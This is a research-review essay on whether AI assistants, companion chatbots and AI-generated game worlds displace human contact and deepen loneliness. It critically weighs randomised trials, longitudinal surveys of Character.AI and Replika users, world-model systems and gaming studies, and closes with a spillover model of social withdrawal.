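These effects are small. A fall of 0.10 SD would take a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. Time spent socializing did not differ clearly on average, but the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. Mood and general well-being did not change. Two weeks after the trial, when participants were free to use AI again, the 14-day group was still 0.16 SD less lonely.

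Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Zhao and colleagues recruited ordinary users, and 84% said productivity was their most frequent purpose. Only 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially. So the results are mostly about what happens when people lose help with writing, searching and everyday decisions.

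This kind of help could affect people's social lives in two ways. It could save time that people then spend with friends, in which case giving up the assistant should leave them with more work and less company. It could also replace contact, because people used to ask each other for much of the same help. Someone who asks an AI for a recipe doesn't call their mother for it, and misses whatever else they would have talked about. The results fit the second account better, since contact rose after people gave up the assistant and working time didn't. But the estimate for working time is imprecise, and the published figures imply a range from a fall of about 0.2 SD to a rise of about 0.1 SD.

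Participants' own explanations were more varied. In written answers, 19% of the 14-day group described seeking more interaction, but only 8% explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which could result from giving up any screen activity, and 42% noticed little or no change. Asking people for help instead of AI is probably part of the explanation, but the study doesn't show how large a part.

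If Zhao and colleagues are right, an assistant could reduce human contact just by being useful, even if it isn't a companion or optimized for engagement. Making it less affectionate wouldn't help. The effect didn't depend on how many minutes a day people had been using AI, but it was larger among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people. An estimate based on the hours people spend with companions, like the 13-minute ceiling for teenagers, would miss this kind of displacement. But the contact that people regained may have been slight, since a two-minute question to a colleague counts as an in-person interaction, and losing a few of those is much less serious than losing a friend.

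### Adding AI and taking it away

The trials look less contradictory when sorted by what the comparison group was doing.

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Loneliness | Contact or social health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, companion | 7 days | No companion | Lower | Not reported |
| Li, supportive chatbot | 14 days | One-sentence journal | No difference | Not reported |
| Guingrich and Graziano, Replika | 21 days | Word games | No difference | No difference |
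| Fréget and colleagues, personal AI conversations | 28 days | Usual habits | Higher | Less contact |
| Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI | 14 days | Giving up AI for one day | Lower | More contact |
| Kirk and colleagues, warm AI | 4 weeks | Cold AI | Part of social health | No difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic AI | 3 weeks | Neutral AI | Not reported | No difference in time with others |
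| Fang and colleagues, voice | 28 days | Text | Slightly lower | No clear difference |

Both trials that found a change in contact compared more AI use with less. The trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and Fang mainly compared versions of an AI. They found that the version made little difference to contact over a few weeks, which could be true even if AI use in general reduces contact. Guingrich and Graziano's trial is the main exception to this pattern, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

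Experiments that add AI also test something different from experiments that remove it. Adding AI shows how it affects people who might never have chosen to confide in a chatbot and who may find the daily conversation a chore. To learn whether AI is displacing company now, it is more relevant to take it away from people who already rely on it. But the effects of removal may not mirror the effects of adoption. People who lose an assistant for two weeks can go back to asking colleagues and relatives who are still around, just as people who left Facebook could still find their friends. That might be harder after everyone has relied on AI for ten years.

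The French and American results point in the same direction, which makes each more believable. However, participants in both trials knew what they had been assigned to do, and both results could be biased the same way. An unwanted daily task might lower people's mood, while people who complete two weeks without AI might feel proud and report a better social life.

Zhao and colleagues' follow-up suggests that self-reports should be treated with caution. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group reported, a difference of 0.43 SD. Among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, however, use did not differ significantly between the groups. The records are noisy and cover only about half of the original participants, but if people misjudged their AI use, they may also have misjudged how many people they met.

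Payment may also have affected the results. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the one-day group could earn $5.71. In the 14-day group, 14% dropped out before the end, compared with 26% of the one-day group, though adjusting for this difference gave similar results. The trial also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone too attached to a companion to accept that offer. Those people may be the most likely to withdraw socially.

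The trials that added AI have a similar gap. In Fang and colleagues' sample, 72% had never used a companion app, and the average participant talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, compared with the hour a day that young Americans who use AI typically spend on it. None of the trials focused on younger teenagers, and, like the Facebook experiment, all were too short to show people losing friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed active Character.AI users about a year apart, so it covers longer and more committed use but lacks random assignment.

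## What happens over a year of use, and who is most affected?

People who use AI companions heavily tend to still be relatively heavy users a year later, and they report spending slightly less time with other people than lighter users do. None of the main long studies measured how much time people spent with others both before and after they started using a companion, so none can show that companions cause social withdrawal. Lonely people turn to chatbots for company, and weaker evidence suggests that the chatbots leave them feeling more isolated. Well-being is lowest among users who have few people to confide in and who use a chatbot for company, although some very lonely users say a companion has helped them.

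### Heavy users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured intensity of use with seven questions about time spent and feelings, such as whether people would be sorry to lose the chatbots or are proud to tell others about them. They asked separately about companionship and about how freely people confided in the chatbots.

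Heavy use tended to persist: someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average at the start was typically about 0.4 standard deviations above average a year later, and had roughly twice the odds of still using chatbots at all. Intensive users also went on to use chatbots more for companionship, even after adjusting for their initial reasons for use. Of the 331 people who kept using chatbots, 173 described the relationship in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 did a year later.

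But there is little sign that use escalated. Average reported daily use was closer to "31–60 minutes" in the first survey and closer to "10–30 minutes" in the second, by which time 108 of the 439 had stopped. Part of that drop is because heavier users were less likely to take the second survey.

### Does less company explain the lower well-being?

Heavier users had slightly lower well-being at the second survey, and the researchers used mediation analysis to ask why. This method splits the link between two things into a part that runs through a third thing and a part that doesn't. Here the third thing is in-person time. In simplified form, the analysis uses two equations:

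$$H_2=d\,X_2+\dots \qquad\qquad W_2=b\,H_2+c\,X_2+r\,W_1+\dots$$

$X$ is companion use, $H$ is in-person time, $W$ is well-being, and the small numbers show which survey each answer comes from. The dots stand for background characteristics such as age and gender, a correction for dropout, and, in the second equation, earlier companion use. If heavier users spend less time with people ($d$), and people who spend more time with others have higher well-being ($b$), then $d$ times $b$ is the part of the link between companion use and well-being that runs through in-person time, and $c$ is the rest.

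| Link, in SD | Intensity of use | Companionship | Confiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion use and in-person time ($d$) | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| In-person time and well-being ($b$) | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Use and well-being, through in-person time ($db$) | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Use and well-being, remainder ($c$) | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

These coefficients are small. A coefficient of −0.17 would put someone whose companion use is one standard deviation above average at about the 43rd percentile for in-person time, instead of the 50th. Gender predicted in-person time slightly better than companion use did. The coefficient of −0.02 would put the same person at about the 49th percentile for well-being.

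The researchers' own figures don't support their conclusion that lower in-person time mainly explains the link between companion use and lower well-being. For intensity of use, the whole link is about −0.08, and in-person time accounts for little more than a quarter of it. The remainder is larger, though not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers left out the 108 people who had quit, the remainder grew to −0.11 and became statistically significant, and in-person time's share fell to about a sixth.

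A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, alongside the questions about current chatbot use. It is therefore unclear whether the heavy users had cut back on seeing people or had always seen fewer. Suppose a user becomes depressed eight months in, stops going out and spends the evenings chatting with the bot. That person would report heavy use, little company and low well-being, and the analysis would count all of it as displacement.

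The researchers tried to address timing by replacing people's later reported use with simulated mixtures of their earlier and later answers. The link with well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as the mixtures included more of the earlier answers. They take this as a sign that the result is robust. The weakening is also what we would expect if unhappiness drives people to chatbots, although it could mean that only recent use matters.

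The question about time spent with other people was also coarse. Its top answer was "more than 3 hours per day", so even asking it twice would not have shown a drop from six hours to four.

The 63% dropout rate is less alarming than it looks, because most of those who dropped out had left Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit them. About nine in ten of those still on the site took part again. The people who returned had been lighter users and less happy than those who didn't. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts for it, but they acknowledge that it can't remove all the bias.

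The main analysis set companion use to zero for people who had quit. Excluding them barely changes the correlation between companion use and in-person time, from −0.17 to −0.16. The correlation is therefore probably real among people like those studied, but it could arise either because companions replace time with other people or because people who spend little time with others turn to companions.

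### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

More frequent surveys show the order of events more clearly. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

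People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Those who increased their social use tended to feel more isolated in the following survey. This is stronger evidence than the Character.AI study's, because feeling isolated in August can't have caused the chatbot use someone reported in April.

The result depends on the measure, though. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that feelings of isolation come and go, while a person's overall sense of connection is more stable. That is plausible, but chance could also explain the difference, because the measure that showed harm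 was a single question and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

A hidden cause could still produce the same sequence. Folk and Dunn checked for sudden changes such as moving house or a breakup. People felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, so breakups are an unlikely explanation. Gradual changes are harder to rule out. For example, slowly worsening depression might lead someone to chatbots in the spring and leave them feeling cut off by the summer.

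On average, social use of chatbots stayed flat over the year, whereas we might expect it to climb if loneliness and chatbot use strongly increased each other. The typical person did not fall into a cycle of growing loneliness and heavier use, but a small group could have done so without moving the average. Folk and Dunn also measured only feelings, not time spent with other people.

### Replika users before and after

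In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues looked for a causal effect by comparing companion users with similar people who had no companion. They identified 3,451 active Replika users by searching a Reddit forum for phrases such as "my Replika". They then collected what each user had posted anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after first appearing in a Replika forum. One comparison group came from forums about Alexa and Google Assistant, and another came from general forums, such as a film forum.

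The researchers matched Replika users with people who had seemed similarly likely to become users, then compared how much each group changed. For example, if the share of posts mentioning loneliness rose by five points among Replika users and by two among their matches, the estimated effect would be three points. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups and of changes that affected everyone on Reddit.

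The final version, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), reports that Replika users wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups did. They also expressed more grief and wrote more about other people. The analysis covered nearly 2,000 users, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

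The researchers' interviews with 18 companion users point to a weakness in this comparison. Many had turned to a companion when they were lonely, after a bereavement or when a relationship ended. A breakup could lead someone to download Replika and also make their posts sadder for a year. Their earlier posts would not show that it was coming, and the person they were matched with would probably not have gone through one.

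Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that companions make human relationships seem more demanding, and that "over time, people stop reaching out". Some interviewees described withdrawing, while others had used the companion to practice difficult conversations, such as one with a supervisor. The Reddit posts don't show which is more common, because they don't record whom people met.

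### Users with few human ties

Averages may matter less than differences between users. Before the year-long study came out, the same research group analyzed a single survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the results, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Intense use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, most strongly among those who came to the chatbots mainly for companionship. People who shared more sensitive information with the chatbots also had lower well-being, whereas confiding in other people is usually associated with higher well-being.

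Asking people their main reason for using a chatbot would miss many who use it for company. Just under 12% of participants named companionship, but about half described the chatbot as something like a friend or partner. Participants sought emotional or social support in more than 80% of the chat sessions they donated.

This does not prove that companions do most harm to isolated people. Isolated companionship users could be the worst off simply because they have two disadvantages at once. An earlier version, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), found that people with small social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and had lower well-being. But the gap in well-being between people with small and large networks was not clearly different for those who used chatbots for companionship and those who didn't. On that test, companionship use neither made up for having few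 friends nor made it worse.

In the same survey, more intense use went with higher well-being overall, the opposite of what the group found a year later. The intensity scale may partly explain this, because it counts pride in using chatbots as a sign of intense use, and proud users tended to be doing well. Average pride was also much lower in the follow-up survey. The two samples probably overlap, so they aren't independent evidence.

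Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American users into five groups, from those who treated the AI mainly as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. On average, users had created their companions 19 months earlier and spent about five and a half hours a week with them, though some spent far more. The closer the bond, the more people felt that their need for care and belonging was met. Loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. If companions greatly relieved or deepened loneliness, we would expect the most attached users to be noticeably less or more lonely than the others. However, the effects could cancel out if lonelier people form closer bonds and then get some relief from them.

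Part of the bond seems to come from the user. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 companion users talked to a plain, generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, the users' views of it had begun to resemble their views of their own companions. Someone prone to close attachment might therefore become attached to almost any chatbot.

### Will companions widen the gap?

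*How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, a September 2026 paper by Qiyang Zhang, Renwen Zhang and Nan Liu, builds a broader argument on these differences. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), the three researchers think people with strong family ties and friendships will use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a hard conversation, while people without such ties will use them as a substitute. They expect the second group to get less practice with real people, which will weaken their social skills and make it harder to find friends. Early internet use showed a similar "rich get richer" pattern, but lonely people online in the 1990s could at least meet one another.

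There is some support for each half of this argument. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science about an experiment in which people who practiced a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to go on and have it. People with few social ties also seek companionship from chatbots more often. The loss of social skills is the least supported step, since none of the studies above measured skills. The paper is a framework for organizing existing evidence and doesn't claim to establish causation.

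Some of the loneliest users report large benefits. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month, 90% were lonely, and 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide, according to SmarterArticles. The study had no comparison group and left out anyone who quit within a month, but it would be wrong to ignore 30 such reports. In another study, Replika users were less lonely and less socially anxious after one, three and five months than a control group with access to counseling and health education, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*.

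There is little direct evidence that companions help disabled and older people, apart from the New York pilot with older adults, which had no comparison group. *My boyfriend is a model* suggests that companions could particularly help people who can't easily meet others. This makes sense, because a companion can't displace visits that would never have happened. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but she says researchers still don't know whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

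The people at greatest risk of harm may not be the ones who would contribute most to mass withdrawal. People who see a friend once a month have very little in-person time left to lose, so even replacing all of it would hardly change the national average. A small reduction among the much larger number of people with ordinary social lives would change it more. Evidence on isolated users is therefore important for protecting them, but it is of little use for estimating how far national averages could fall.

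### Separating choice from effect

The evidence that lonely people choose AI companions is fairly strong. It comes from both of Folk and Dunn's measures, the Character.AI survey, and the interviews with Replika users. The evidence that companions make people lonelier is weaker, because it comes from only one of Folk and Dunn's measures and from Reddit posts that a breakup or bereavement could explain. The French trial of daily AI conversations makes this second claim more believable because it assigned people at random. The only evidence of a year-long loss of in-person time is the correlation of −0.17.

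Asking about in-person time in every survey would be an easy improvement. Researchers could then see whether people start going out less before or after their companion use rises. They still couldn't rule out that something else, such as depression, causes both.

Random assignment would show whether companion use reduces time with other people. Zhao and colleagues have shown that researchers can pay people to give up AI and check that they comply, but few of their participants used it for company. The most informative study would recruit committed companion users, pay a random half to stop for several months, and record everyone's time with others before, during and after the break. If the people who stopped saw more of their friends, the companion had been taking up time they would have spent with them. If they saw no more of anyone and felt lonelier, it had been providing company they otherwise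 lacked. The study would need to include enough people with few human ties to show whether the result is different for them.

By a common rule of thumb, such a study would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. Measuring people's in-person time at the start would reduce that to about 700 per group if in-person time were as stable as well-being was in the Character.AI study.

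An experiment that takes companions away could be dangerous for some users. Some of the students who used Replika said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. For the most isolated people, it would be safer to offer a companion to a random half of those who want one but don't yet have one, and give it to the rest some months later.

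## What would AI-generated worlds add?

AI-generated worlds could keep home entertainment interesting for longer and provide company in games that now depend on other people. No study has yet measured whether these worlds cause social withdrawal, and the most prominent public system supports only about a minute of continuous play. The available evidence comes from ordinary games and virtual worlds, which have attracted hundreds of millions of people without a collapse in work or social life. In the best causal study, gaming improved people's well-being, but a small share of players do lose control of how much they play. AI players that can replace humans would probably reduce human contact more than better graphics.

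### How a world model draws a playable scene

In an ordinary game, programmers write the rules, artists build the objects, and software called a game engine works out what the player should see. A world model can do without all of this. It is a video generator that has learned from large amounts of footage what usually comes next, and it takes the player's actions into account. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, describe one called LingBot-World 2.0 and write its task as:

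$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T\mid a_1,\dots,a_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\,a_{\le t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the video frame at moment $t$ and $a_t$ is the user's action at that moment, such as pressing a key or typing an instruction. Each frame depends only on the frames before it and the user's actions so far. Suppose a player standing on a bridge turns left and types that it should start to snow. The model generates frames that could plausibly follow, with the river coming into view and the first flakes falling. It then uses those frames, along with the earlier ones, to generate the next.

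This feedback lets small errors build up until textures smear and buildings warp. The model is also slow because it starts each frame as random noise and cleans it up over many steps. Gao and colleagues trained a faster model that needs only a few steps, and trained it on long stretches of its own output so that errors would build up less. They ran it for over an hour and saw no loss of picture quality.

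The world still doesn't stay the same, because the model has no map. A house behind the player exists only in earlier frames, and the model can use only a limited number of them. Once the frames showing the house are dropped, a player who turns around will probably find a different house. Gao and colleagues call this the most fundamental limitation of their system. Keeping more frames would help, but it takes more computing power the longer someone plays.

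*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well world models can redraw a place after the camera has looked away. It gave six open models the same recorded video of a scene and had them generate the moment when the camera turns back. The models generally did worse when the camera returned from a new position than when it returned to a view they had already been shown, which suggests they retain pictures of a place better than its layout. *PlayGen2* (2026) cites another test, WorldProbe, in which recent models also changed places and objects between visits.

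One solution is to bring back the game engine. In *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an engine keeps track of the rules, the score and every object, including those out of sight. It draws a crude version of the scene, with buildings as plain boxes and trees as cylinders topped with spheres, and the video model paints over it. An AI coding agent can add to the game during play. If a player opens a door with nothing behind it, the agent can add a storeroom with a locked chest, and the engine will keep track of the chest from then on. This design offers less variety, since Zhang and colleagues train a separate video model for each game and have shown only shooting and driving games.

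### What people can use at the end of 2026

Google DeepMind's latest world model, Genie 4, turns a picture or written description into a scene with sound. Users can change the weather or add characters while they explore, and the characters can talk to them. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* says that continuous interaction is limited to around a minute and that details drift. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) cites a report in The Verge that scenes can stay coherent for up to two minutes. Google opened Genie 4 to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on November 18, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026). That plan cost $250 a month when it launched in 2025.

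| System | Picture | How long a session holds up | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (2025) | 720p, 24 frames a second | Minutes, but 60 seconds for the public | Google's servers |
| Genie 4 | Not stated | About a minute | Google's servers |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 720p, 60 frames a second | Over an hour, but places change | Several processors; a smaller version needs one |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | 480p, 60 frames a second | The engine keeps the world's state | One consumer graphics card |

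The Genie 3 figures come from NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, except for the public cap, which comes from Gizmodo. Sessions last minutes in the laboratory but only 60 seconds for the public, which suggests that cost or caution limits them in addition to the technology. The limit may not last long. *LongForcing* (2026) describes test runs in which a model kept generating for up to 24 hours, although these don't show that anyone would want to stay.

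Multiplayer versions of these worlds are less developed. Google DeepMind lists interactions between several users in a shared world as an unsolved research problem. Gao and colleagues have built an interface for multiple players, and an engine like the one in Matrix-Game 4.0 could show each player the same world from a different angle.

Computing costs also limit these worlds. A companion uses computing power only when it answers a message, but a world running at 24 frames a second needs 86,400 frames an hour, even if the player is standing still. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) describes a demo in which people move a camera through generated scenes at up to 15 frames a second, streamed from cloud processors. The demo costs clearly more to run than ordinary graphics on a player's own machine, according to 凤凰网's *World Labs推出Frameboy* (2026). As with companions, a flat subscription gives the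 company little reason to prolong a session.

That restraint disappears if the world runs on the player's own hardware, because extra hours of play would then cost the developer almost nothing. Matrix-Game 4.0 takes about a ninth of a second to respond to a key press on an RTX 5090, a graphics card that launched at $1,999. In its fastest mode, it also reaches 58 frames a second on an RTX 5070 Ti, which launched at $749.

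For now, AI reaches far more players by helping people build ordinary games. Roblox, a platform where users make games for each other, said that more than 80% of its 100 most-played games used AI to speed up their creation in October 2026 (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI*). The figure doesn't measure how much of each game AI made. *A massive AI experiment is playing out in video games* (Olson, 2026) describes Roblox as an exception to the widespread hostility toward AI-made art. The company has also been developing a tool for making games with AI on a phone (Washenko, 2026, *Roblox will offer AI-generated game creation on mobile later this year*).

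Use of AI characters and AI video has been uneven. In May 2025 the game Fortnite let players recruit Darth Vader and talk to him aloud, with AI generating his replies. Players quickly got him to swear, and the developer, Epic Games, issued a fix. OpenAI's Sora app, a feed of short AI-generated videos, passed a million downloads within five days of its launch in autumn 2025, but OpenAI announced the following March that it would close the app. The AI-generated worlds in which people already spend hours are probably text, such as the role-play on Character.AI, whose users have shown that an invented world can hold people's attention without graphics.

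### Would people get tired of a world that never ends?

Players usually finish a game's story, learn its maps and move on, and a studio may need years to make the next game. An AI-generated world could keep adding places and events. In LingBot-World 2.0, a second AI model uses the current scene to generate possible next events, such as nightfall or a whale drifting through the clouds, which the player can trigger by pressing a key.

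The model that Aguiar and colleagues used to study gaming and young men's work shows why this could matter. In that model, the value of one more hour of an activity falls as the hours $h$ add up:

$$\text{value of one more hour}\;\propto\;\theta^{\,1-1/\eta}\,h^{-1/\eta}$$

Better graphics raise the quality $\theta$, which makes every hour more enjoyable in the same proportion. Fresh content would mainly raise $\eta$, which measures how slowly the activity becomes dull. For illustration, if $\eta$ is 2, extra time after four hours is half as valuable as it was after one hour, and if $\eta$ is 4, it is 71% as valuable. A world that kept producing new things to do could therefore lengthen long sessions in particular.

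But people can get bored even when content is endless. No Man's Sky, released in 2016, used mathematical rules to generate about 18 quintillion planets. Within weeks, the number of people playing it at once on the Steam store had fallen by more than half, and many players complained that the planets felt alike. Its developers won players back over the following years by adding things to do, including better ways to play together. World models can produce much more varied scenes, but players could still lose interest if nothing that happens in those scenes has consequences.

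Tailoring the world to each player might help with that. Game studios already adjust difficulty and offers to individual players, but they can't write a new story for each one. A system that generates the world could learn that one player likes being needed by villagers and another likes winning arguments, and give each player more of what they like. Gao and colleagues trained their system to predict video, not to keep people playing, but its design would let a company add a reward model like the ones Chai and Meta use, scoring events instead of replies. A player who got used to a world that always suited them might also find spending time with other people slightly less rewarding, as people who talked to a flattering AI did in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

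### Castronova's exodus

In *Exodus to the Virtual World* (2007), the economist Edward Castronova predicted that within a generation or two, hundreds of millions of people would spend much of their time in virtual worlds because life there was more fun. He expected their absence to affect workplaces and communities, and thought governments would have to make ordinary life more enjoyable to compete. Castronova had previously studied the economy of EverQuest, an online fantasy game, and about a fifth of the players he surveyed said they thought of its world as the place where they lived.

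He was right about the number of people. Roblox alone reported an average of 151.5 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. They spent 39.6 billion hours on it that quarter, or about 2.8 hours per user for each day they played.

The withdrawal Castronova expected is much harder to find. Americans spent only 12 more minutes a day on games and leisure computer use in 2025 than in 2015, and even the best-known estimate is that gaming reduced young men's work by about 2%. No government has redesigned public life to compete with games. The forecast covered a generation or two, which has not yet passed, so it could still come true, but so far most people seem to fit virtual worlds around their jobs and families.

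More immersive technology hasn't been enough on its own to draw crowds to virtual worlds. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality, but its social world, Horizon Worlds, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in late 2022, according to the Wall Street Journal. Meta's original goal was 500,000. Roblox, with its blocky characters, was far more popular. People seem to choose virtual worlds for what they can do there and whom they can meet, which is a reason to doubt that realistic video will draw crowds by itself.

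### Is gaming bad for players?

The best evidence comes from a shortage of consoles in Japan during the pandemic. Retailers used lotteries to decide who could buy a Nintendo Switch or PlayStation 5, so chance determined which entrants got one. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (Egami et al., 2024) used surveys of 97,602 people, about 8,000 of whom had entered a lottery.

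Owning a console increased play and improved well-being by 0.1 to 0.6 SD, depending on the console and the measure (psychological distress or life satisfaction). The benefit of extra play shrank beyond about three hours a day. This is strong evidence that gaming doesn't usually make people miserable, but weaker evidence about withdrawal, since someone can feel better while seeing fewer people. The pandemic had also ruled out many other activities, so a new console probably took less time away from other people than it would in a normal year.

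Effects are smaller among ordinary players. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre et al., 2022) followed 38,935 players of seven games for six weeks, using play times recorded by the publishers. Playing more had little or no effect on how people felt later.

These averages can hide a minority who do badly. The World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder, in which a person loses control over play, puts it ahead of other interests and continues despite harm, normally for at least a year. Stevens and colleagues (2021) combined 53 studies and estimated that about 3% of people have it, or about 2% when they counted only studies with better sampling. Przybylski and colleagues (2017) found a lower rate of 0.3% to 1%, using related criteria in four large surveys. The estimates vary because researchers disagree about how to tell a disorder from an absorbing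 hobby. Some people with the diagnosis may have withdrawn before they began to play heavily.

Play time is also unevenly spread. *Condensing Steam* (O'Neill et al., 2016) examined more than 100 million Steam accounts and found that the most active fifth had logged roughly four-fifths of all the hours. Abandoned accounts exaggerate the imbalance, but a small group can still have a large effect on the total. If 2% of Americans played for eight hours a day, they would account for nearly 10 of the 37 minutes per day that the average person spends on games and leisure computer use. Another group of the same size would raise the average by almost as much as it has risen since 2015. AI-generated worlds could therefore noticeably raise the national average without changing most people's habits, if they turned many moderate players into very heavy ones.

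### Replacing the other players

Gaming often involves other people. *Teens and Video Games Today* (2024), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 85% of US teenagers said they played video games. Of those players, nearly nine in ten played with others, in person or online, and 47% had made a friend online through a game. In a 2007 study by Cole and Griffiths, about three-quarters of 912 players of online role-playing games said they had made good friends through the games. These players had volunteered for the study, so the share is probably lower among players in general.

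An AI-generated world would offer company without any of these people. AI teammates would be available at 3 a.m., stay as long as the user did and play whatever the user chose. For some people that would be an improvement. About four in ten of the teenage players in Pew's survey said someone had called them an offensive name during a game. A shy player might also practice with AI teammates before joining human ones.

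Games have already begun to make this substitution. Fortnite has mixed computer-controlled players into its matches since 2019, partly so that beginners can win sometimes. In January 2025, Krafton, which makes the shooting game PUBG, announced an AI teammate that can talk with the player and share equipment.

How much would be lost if AI replaced other players depends on what those players provide. *"Alone Together?"* (Ducheneaut et al., 2006) found that World of Warcraft players spent much of their time playing by themselves in the presence of others, who served as an audience and a source of entertainment. An AI crowd could probably fill that role. It would be a poorer replacement for the friends people make in a regular team, who may notice when someone stops turning up.

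Players may also prefer humans. Weibel and colleagues (2008) found that people enjoyed an online game more against a human-controlled opponent than a computer-controlled one. But the computer opponents of 2008 couldn't hold a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues have since found that an AI companion can relieve loneliness about as well as a person can, at least for the length of a chat. Nobody has tested whether AI teammates can do the same over months of play.

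Time diaries count an evening of online play with friends as time alone, so they would show almost no change if AI teammates replaced human ones. The loss would show up later, if at all, as fewer face-to-face meetings, since about four in ten of the players in Cole and Griffiths's study had met friends from a game in person.

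## Could individual withdrawal spread through a society?

Withdrawal by a small group of users would barely change national averages. Mass withdrawal would require very wide use, a large degree of withdrawal by each user, or some process by which their withdrawal leads other people to withdraw. Going out plausibly becomes less worthwhile when fewer other people do it, but nobody has measured how strong that effect is. The need to earn a living probably does the most to limit withdrawal from work. When researchers gave low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, the recipients worked only about an hour and a half less a week.

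### What individual losses add up to

If 5% of adults each lost 30 minutes of in-person time a day, the average would fall by 1.5 minutes (0.05 × 30), or about 0.3% of the 7.3 waking hours a day that Americans spend with others. Average time spent socializing fell by four times as much between 2015 and 2025.

The table below repeats the calculation with British figures. Before their trial of warm and cold chatbots, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how often they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. The losses per person are invented.

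| Who loses time | Share of adults | Daily loss per person | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 4% | 30 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Weekly users | 8% | 30 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Anyone who used AI this way in the past year | 33% | 30 minutes | 9.9 minutes |
| Daily users | 4% | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes |

Only the last two rows match or exceed the fall in socializing, and neither is realistic at present. Most of the 33% used AI this way less than once a week. A loss of two and a half hours a day is much more than the time the average Character.AI user reported chatting. The French trial of daily AI conversations suggests that people can lose more time with others than they spend chatting, but the difference is probably not that large.

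These figures count only the users' own time. *Living with AI Companions* points out that when users turn from friends and family to a companion, their friends and family lose company too. Suppose two friends usually spend Tuesday evening together, and one stays in with a companion instead. If the other finds nobody else to see, both lose an evening of company, and the 1.5 minutes becomes 3. But if one person drops out of a group of five, the other four can still see each other.

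### When other people stay in

The loss could also spread to people who have never met a companion user, because an evening out is usually better when other people are there. Suppose the people of a town decide each evening whether to go out, and a share $x$ of them do. Going out is worth

$$b+s\,x$$

where $b$ is what people get from it no matter who else comes, such as a good film, and $s$ measures how much company adds. The value of staying in differs from person to person and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People go out if that is worth more to them than staying in. Because the values are spread evenly, the share of people who prefer to go out is also $b+sx$. The town settles down when this equals the share already going out:

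$$x=b+s\,x\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{b}{1-s}$$

With $b=0.4$ and $s=0.5$, 80% of people go out. Suppose an AI companion makes staying in worth 0.05 more to everyone. If people ignored what others did, 5% of the town would switch to staying in. But their absence makes going out worth 0.025 less, so another 2.5% stay in, then another 1.25%, and so on. The share going out falls to (0.4 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.5), or 70%. The spillover doubles the direct effect here, and in general multiplies it by $1/(1-s)$.

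In this example, the companion improves everyone's evenings at home but leaves three-quarters of the town worse off. The people who still go out find less company, and some of those who now stay in would have preferred the town as it was.

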